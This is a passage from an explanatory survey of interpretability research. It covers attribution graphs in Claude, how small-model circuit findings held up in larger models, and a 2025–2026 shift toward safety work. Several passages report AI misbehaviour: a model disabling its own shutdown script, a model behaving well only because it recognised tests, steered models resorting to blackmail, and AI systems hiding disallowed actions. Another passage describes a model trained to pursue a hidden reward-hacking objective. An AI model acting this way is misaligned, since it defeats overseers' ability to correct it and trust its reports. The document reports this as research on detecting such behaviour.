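A stand-in that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and hold these fixed. For each layer and token, they add an error node equal to the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. If the layer produces 10 and the features produce 8, the error node is 2. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is automatic, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

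With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between one feature and the next is a plain sum. The contribution of a source feature to a target feature, called an edge, is

edge = activation of source × weight from source to target

An edge's weight sums the effects along every path between its two nodes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The table gives invented numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

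| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature that promotes naming a capital | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Dallas feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the Austin feature has a threshold of 1, its activation is 3.0. Reversing the sign of the Texas feature's activation changes its edge to −1.2 and the total to 0.6, which switches the Austin feature off. Each edge is exact, unlike an attribution patching score, but only within the local replacement model.

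Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them in three steps:

1. Ignore the signs of the edges and divide each by the total entering its target. Texas supplies 1.2 / 3.0 = 40% of the input to the Austin feature.
2. Multiply these shares along every route to the output and add the routes together. If the Austin feature supplies half of the output's input, Texas has 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the influence by that route.
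3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

If A is the matrix of shares from step 1, step 2 computes A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. A looser threshold keeps more of the explanation, as measured by the completeness score, which is how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On one prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a looser one left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

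In the last step, researchers label the features by hand from the texts that activate them, much as early researchers studied InceptionV1 by hand. They also group features with similar roles manually, because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce every grouping they needed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same day. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, which also include two-digit addition, come from that quarter, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

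Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt contained two routes to the answer, one through the state and one through a memorised link between the two cities. Features for Dallas excited features for Texas, which excited features that promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" excited others that promote naming a capital, and these also fed into "Austin". The memorised link appeared as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

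The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Claude answered with something other than a capital.

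In a stronger test, the researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify a set of California features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

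A graph can also contradict what researchers expect. Claude completed a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although the group had expected Claude to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

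### How the causal check changed

The indirect-object study used patching both to find the circuit and to test it. The 2025 work used gradients and fixed weights to find the circuit, then tested it by intervening in the original model. The practice of changing an activation and checking a prediction therefore carried over from a 124-million-parameter model to a commercial one.

The check became less strict. Redwood had argued for patching in real activations from other prompts instead of artificial values. But the Claude experiments often set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero usually didn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when the features are set to zero. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest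 effect.

Some confirmations are also nearly automatic. The experiments hold attention fixed and override the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. Within that range, a feature will almost certainly have the direct effect that the graph predicts, because the same fixed weights produce both. The later effects, such as changes to the answer, are the informative ones, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight.

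The largest loss in attribution graphs is that they don't explain where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude correctly chooses (B), 1945, but the graph only traces the answer to a feature active on the text after "(b)". It doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through the choice of where to attend. The graphs miss induction heads for the same reason, and the group calls this "a kind of regression" from its own earlier methods.

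Graphs can fail in other ways:

- When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the group could not trace why Claude refused.
- Graphs normally contain only active features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, researchers need to know why such a feature was off, so they have to compare it with a prompt where it was on.
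- Features can be too narrow. The group wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

### Graphs for open models

During 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions together on Neuronpedia. Anthropic applied the released tools to two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Training time helps explain the choice of small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, while one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

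Other groups used components that needed less compute. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used an ordinary transcoder for each layer and drew a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. It looked for patterns in the shape of the graphs that would show whether a step was correct, rather than trying to interpret the circuits, so it relied less on the labels people give to features.

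### Does the replacement work like the original?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Texas graph to question the whole approach. Researchers train a transcoder to match the outputs of the component it replaces, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a graph might describe a process that occurs only in the replacement. The paper compares the replacement to a laboratory animal studied in place of another species.

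Ameisen and colleagues had raised this problem themselves. They wrote that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function, and that this would show only on unfamiliar inputs. So they measured agreement after an intervention. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also perturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Agreement got much worse over further layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were, if anything, slightly less faithful after these interventions.

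The California swap is also a partial reply. If the Texas features existed only in the replacement model, changing them in Claude would not have produced "Sacramento". The swap shows that Claude uses something close to those directions when it picks a capital. It is weaker evidence about how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas, because the researchers measured the Texas features with the transcoder. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of proxies like the transcoder among the field's open problems.

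Another objection is that transcoders may be unnecessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It also separates two measures that people often treat as one, because a transcoder may reconstruct each layer's output well while the model built from it still predicts different tokens from the original. Earlier that year, Arora and colleagues had traced circuits using ordinary neurons.

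Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found them substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure they used. They still expected neuron graphs to yield useful insights. If many features turn out to be neurons, unfaithful replacement is less of a worry for those features, since they correspond to actual parts of the model. It would also be harder to justify spending thousands of processor hours to find them.

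## Small-model findings checked again in larger models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who drew attribution graphs of Claude were mostly looking for new mechanisms. Others checked whether particular results from small models also held in larger ones, or when the same model was trained again.

### An early test on Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied manual circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 560 times as many as GPT-2 small. They chose multiple-choice questions because the smaller Chinchilla models could not answer them by letter. On a standard test with four options, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 26%. The researchers studied how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter, but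 not how it works out which answer is correct.

Chinchilla has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, and 45 of them accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's score. Patching in all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that prompt. Some of these heads attend to the correct letter and copy it, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary". Earlier heads, called content gatherers, move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where it determines which letter the copying heads attend to.

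Working out what the copying heads represent was harder. The researchers compressed the vectors that steer these heads' attention to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that those dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute, though Chinchilla also did badly on those questions. Patching worked in a model with 70 billion parameters, but it did not produce a description that predicted the heads' behaviour on new inputs.

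### Induction heads and in-context learning

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

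*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered another explanation for this ability. Adding up the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, produced a vector that made the model do the task when inserted into a prompt without examples. Some of these heads did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction on repeated random tokens. To score it as a function-vector head, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer. The top 2% of heads on each score had no overlap in seven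 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

Heads on one list still tended to score fairly high on the other, so disabling induction heads also disabled some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled each kind while sparing the top heads of the other, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as much harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. On the 2022 measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

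Function-vector heads also appear later in training, and many start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads help function-vector heads form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a billion-parameter model with little reward for copying. They left out of the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total.

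| | Ordinary model | Model trained without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that copying cannot solve | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, when no example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The altered model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying. The accuracies in the table are low, the main comparison uses only one training run of each model, and some weak induction heads still formed. Even so, the result makes it less likely that models must learn to copy before they can learn tasks from examples.

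The 2022 claim about induction heads held in part. They appear in every model family Yin and Steinhardt tested, and they explain the copying that the 2022 score mostly measures, but they are not the main way larger models learn a task from examples. Function-vector heads may not be a single mechanism. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them, in three Pythia models, into heads that write the task information and heads that cancel it.

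### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the same types of head in GPT-2 medium, which is nearly three times as large, but one type behaved differently. The negative name movers in the small model lower the right answer's score, while the one in the medium model attends only to the second "John" and helps by lowering John's score. It had the largest effect of any head.

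Merullo and his co-authors then gave GPT-2 medium a different task, naming the colour of one object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as on the indirect-object task. In place of the S-inhibition heads, the model used content gatherers, which Lieberum and colleagues had just described in Chinchilla. This finding therefore carried over from a large model to a small one. The S-inhibition heads were active on the colour task but gave no useful signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do on the indirect-object task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

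Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved snapshot, they measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step of the circuit. The heads that act directly on the output always accounted for more than 70%, and the earlier steps generally for more than 50%. In these models, the algorithm persisted even though the heads carrying it out changed. For example, one head in the smallest model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one after 30 billion, and other heads took over.

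Models from different families are less alike. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points. The three models each use about a billion parameters per token.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
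| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concluded that each model solves the task in its own way, but the table exaggerates the differences. Disabling the name movers in Pythia did not hurt performance, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer the wrong name. This is expected if other heads can stand in for the name movers, as they do in GPT-2 small. In OLMoE, disabling the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Xu does not explain the discrepancy, which is a reason to be careful with the other numbers.

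Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that disabling one head removed over 80% of the logit difference in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, while the same effect in Pythia models required disabling two to five. Venkatesh attributes this to a design in which groups of heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head is in the first layer, as is the head that matters most for recalling facts. A first-layer head can't get information from earlier heads about which name to avoid, so it more likely supplies something that many later computations need. If so, finding it does little to explain how the model picks a name.

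The wording of the prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on sentences that name the recipient first scored 0.87 on those sentences and 0.54 on sentences that name the recipient second. The original account held in part, since the same types of head recur in larger models, but the particular heads differ, and so does how much each type contributes.

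### Universality

In 2020 Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features and circuits form in different models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* under favourable conditions, using five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for neurons in different copies that were active on the same text, using 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best match in each other copy, averaged across those copies, exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% in GPT-2 small met this threshold.

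The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050. They also seem to matter more than their number suggests. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling them changed predictions noticeably, while disabling all the others had very little effect.

A feature spread over many neurons would fail this test even if every model had it, so researchers also compared the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. Only 30% of the 131,000 features had a close match. If two dictionaries for one model differ this much, a mismatch between dictionaries for two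 models is weak evidence that the models differ.

The unmatched features may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that they carry little of the information needed for prediction, and that they lie in regions of activation space that recur across training runs but are divided differently in each. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on four models, using adapters to translate their activations into a shared space. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). The overlap was just as high for a model not used to train the dictionary. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because the adapters are designed to make the models comparable.

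Attention heads recur across models more reliably than individual neurons do. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that when copies of a 14-million-parameter model are trained separately, heads that attend to the previous token appear at similar points in training. Universality failed for most individual neurons, held for some common types of attention head, and remains uncertain for dictionary features.

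### One feature, one direction

In the 2022 toy models, each feature had a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions. The circle puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a single line would put them at opposite ends. Changing a model's position on the circle also changed its answers to questions about which day comes a given number of days later.

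Olah responded in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the 2022 definition had mixed up the claim that every feature has a single dimension with the claim that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. He thought most interpretability work could manage without the first claim, but that losing the second would mean going "back to the drawing board". A circle fits the second claim, because each point on it gives a direction that the model can scale and add to others. Olah suggested telling a true circle from seven separate features by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

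Anthropic found a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, the model has to keep a running count of the characters in the line. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. The curve makes it easier to distinguish nearby counts such as 41 and 42 than a single direction would, and it avoids using a separate direction for every count, which would take well over a hundred dimensions for long lines.

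Each dictionary feature responds to a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges, much as each curve neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a range of angles. Some attention heads rotate the curve that represents the count so that the current count aligns with the line's width when little room is left. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word.

The claim that every feature has one direction turned out to be false, but Olah's broader version of linearity still holds in these cases. A dictionary splits a curve like this into several features at partly arbitrary points, which may be one reason two dictionaries for the same model differ.

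### Addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 112. They worked out from the weights that the network converts each number into angles, like positions of a clock hand. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number a. It can then add angles by multiplication:

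cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ over frequencies cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer may have a cosine close to 1 at one frequency but not at all of them, so its total is lower. The network used only five frequencies.

Modulo 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the hand ends at 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

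Ordinary addition needs more than this, because the total does not return to 0. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two routes. One roughly estimates the sum. The other uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 to find that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

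The second route computes the same thing as a clock with ten positions, but in the graph it looks like a lookup table. The model could still be using a circle, since sparse dictionaries tend to split circles into separate features. The evidence for the clock is better in open models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. The helix combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

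The Fourier method carried over in part to larger models. Models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers with repeating patterns, and some seem to add them as angles. But the method explained nearly everything the small network did, whereas finding the last digit is only half of Claude's calculation, and nobody has shown that Claude finds it by rotation.

### What recurred

| Original claim | Found again | Not found again | Verdict |
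|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads are the main source of in-context learning | Heads that copy repeated sequences | Their leading role in learning tasks from examples | Held in part |
| 26 heads identify the indirect object | Types of head and the main steps | The same heads and division of work | Held in part |
| Features and circuits recur across models | Common types of attention head | Most individual neurons | Held in part |
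| Each feature has one direction | Features that combine by addition | A single dimension for every feature | Failed |
| Networks add by rotation | Circular representations of numbers | The complete method, in Claude | Held in part |

Findings about general types of mechanism held up better in larger models than findings about specific mechanisms. Researchers can expect a new model to have attention heads that copy, heads that attend to the previous token, and circular representations of things that repeat in a cycle, but they can't know in advance which heads these are or how much a given behaviour depends on them.

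Part of this pattern comes from the way researchers test. A loose description, such as "a head that attends to a name and copies it", is easier to match again than a particular list of 26 heads. Xu looked only for types of head that earlier work had named, so that search could not show whether a model does something new. But researchers did find new types, function-vector heads and content gatherers, using activation patching, a method they had already used on small models.

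Most of these tests also used models much smaller than frontier models. Apart from Chinchilla and Claude, which their developers' own researchers studied, the models had at most about 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 uses 13 times as many for each token. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of solutions. If so, mechanisms could vary more between large models than the tests on names and dates suggest.

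## A change of aims at the laboratories, 2025 to 2026

While some researchers checked small-model findings in larger models, others asked whether the newer methods had practical uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It built versions that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but could not say how small the error needed to be. In 2025 the team tried autoencoders on a safety task, and a much simpler method did better. By December 2026, full reverse-engineering was no longer the main aim of the interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic.

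### Detecting harmful requests

In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The eight researchers included Nanda, Conmy and McDougall. Their baseline was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each dimension of the model's activation vector h:

score = w · h + b

The alternative used the activations of k features from a sparse autoencoder:

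score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

People can understand this kind of detector if k is small and the features have clear meanings. The team expected such a detector to depend less on accidental patterns in its training prompts and so work better on unfamiliar ones.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 features combined could fit them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information that the task needed, as critics of its reconstruction loss had feared.

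Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found much the same on 113 datasets, so the result does not seem to depend on harmful intent being an unusually easy concept for a linear probe. They looked for an advantage from autoencoders where training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and where the test data differed from the training data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on one dataset but gave no consistent benefit. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but promising early results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, as they describe in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*.

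Marks and colleagues had repaired a classifier of people's professions by removing irrelevant autoencoder features, but deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. The repair is therefore weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first seemed, though the features may still be real. There may be few tasks on which looking inside a model is worth the extra effort.

### Steering on AxBench

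Researchers also use features for steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

new h = h + strength × direction

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters bring a given concept into their answers. The 500 concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features. One method used the direction of the feature labeled with the concept. Others learned from example answers written by a language model, which had been told to include the concept without copying words from its definition. The simplest method was to ask for the concept in the prompt.

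A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat one word. Prompting averaged about 0.9 and the autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2. Fine-tuning fell between the two.

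Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the low scores in 2025 understated how well the features can steer a model. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. Even the parts of the procedure that rely only on interpretability picked features whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well. The 2025 scores were probably low in part because automatic labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write.

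This reply defends the features but loses some of their original appeal, which was that autoencoders find features without anyone saying what to look for. Once the procedure is supervised, it competes with other methods that can learn from the same examples. The features match LoRA but still do worse than prompting on this benchmark.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team advised researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a "proxy task" that measures progress towards that goal on current models, and try the simplest methods first. It gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though it still considered autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Where researchers already know what they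 want to study, it advised them to build a dataset instead.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model took the tests:

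v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that does not)

new h = h − strength × v

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this vector. The exact rate is hard to interpret because some of the vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests led it to blackmail someone, but several others did not. A vector can also have side effects unrelated to whether the model recognises a test.

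DeepMind thought interpretability researchers were the best people for this project, although it did not count the project as mechanistic interpretability. The team listed five things these researchers do especially well. The last column below adds a comparable practice from earlier work.

| Advantage | DeepMind's example | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Working with a model's internals | Steering against awareness of tests | Activation patching |
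| Deep investigation of one question | Audits of suspected misbehaviour | Months spent on ten curve neurons |
| Testing hypotheses with no known answer | Whether self-preservation drives blackmail | Ruling out a clock detector |
| Finding what drove a particular behaviour | Why a model resisted shutdown | Tracing the rhyme "rabbit" in Claude |
| Discovery without a prior hypothesis | Features for names a model does or doesn't recognise | High-low frequency detectors |

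All five are skills that a researcher could have even if every published circuit turned out to be wrong. The list is direct evidence that skills carried forward, but it comes from people with an interest in showing that their training is still useful. DeepMind admits that the ability to test hypotheses is hardly unique to interpretability.

The shutdown investigation shows that a project may need little of the older technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting goals had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The researchers did not examine any activations, and only the habit of controlled comparison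 carried over from earlier work. DeepMind sees little difference between choosing careful edits to a prompt and designing an activation patching experiment.

DeepMind cites findings from small models mainly as obstacles, including superposition and the self-repair that Wang and colleagues had seen in the backup heads of GPT-2 small. It also advises against exploring toy models or GPT-2 small without a convincing link to a larger goal, because their quirks may not generalise.

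Lindsey's team works with fewer rules. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 project began with curiosity about what would happen if steering made the model think it was in real use. DeepMind recommends allowing about two weeks for this kind of exploration before looking for a task to validate it. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can be more relaxed because the team is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is more left to find. Most outside researchers don't have that access.

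### Anthropic's two statements of priorities

In January 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team based its plans for the next few months on its results with sparse autoencoders. Notes published with the plan describe features in models with billions of parameters, including some that respond to the same concept in many languages. The team was also training networks to predict a later activation from an earlier one, an early form of the transcoder.

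The same notes report trouble with much smaller networks, which had 16 to 64 neurons per layer and classified handwritten digits. Many of the features found by the team's autoencoders matched a particular way of drawing a digit, but accurate reconstruction needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. The team could not tell whether these were the networks' true features or only clusters of similar images, and left open whether features in general were more than a "pragmatically useful abstraction".

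Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had earlier aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, he wrote, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

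One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes reading what the model wrote, a simple method DeepMind relied on in the Gemini shutdown case, less dependable than it was in 2025. Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability researchers are well placed to help.

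Older methods still help to answer such questions. In Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

They traced the drop to attention. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to lower the attention scores of the correct answer, so the heads that normally pick it out no longer attended to it. Steering against that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The study combined dictionary features, a causal check, and Elhage and colleagues' distinction between where a head attends and what it moves. It also explained a change in attention, which the attribution graphs published eight months earlier could not do.

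### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a test of whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. Samuel Marks, who had co-led the work on sparse feature circuits, helped run it. The researchers taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model went on to exploit others too, although the training had never rewarded it for doing so. The researchers therefore knew the model's objective, much as researchers know the true features in toy models of superposition.

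Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only send it prompts.

This is better evidence for interpretability than a low reconstruction error, because the teams had to reach a conclusion that could be wrong. It supports autoencoders in particular less strongly, because the teams had several methods available and semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, proved a good baseline. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, especially when the training data discusses it at length.

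Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this kind of test with AI agents as the investigators. They gave the agents a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description:

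activation → description → reconstructed activation

The new tool has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a short list of active features. Agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the baselines did, and could succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

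Because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Kantamneni, who had shown a year earlier how often simple probes match autoencoders, was one of the three lead researchers.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, closely resembles the older logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix U to a middle layer's vector, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix J that approximates what those layers do:

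logit lens: scores = U h

Jacobian lens: scores = U J h

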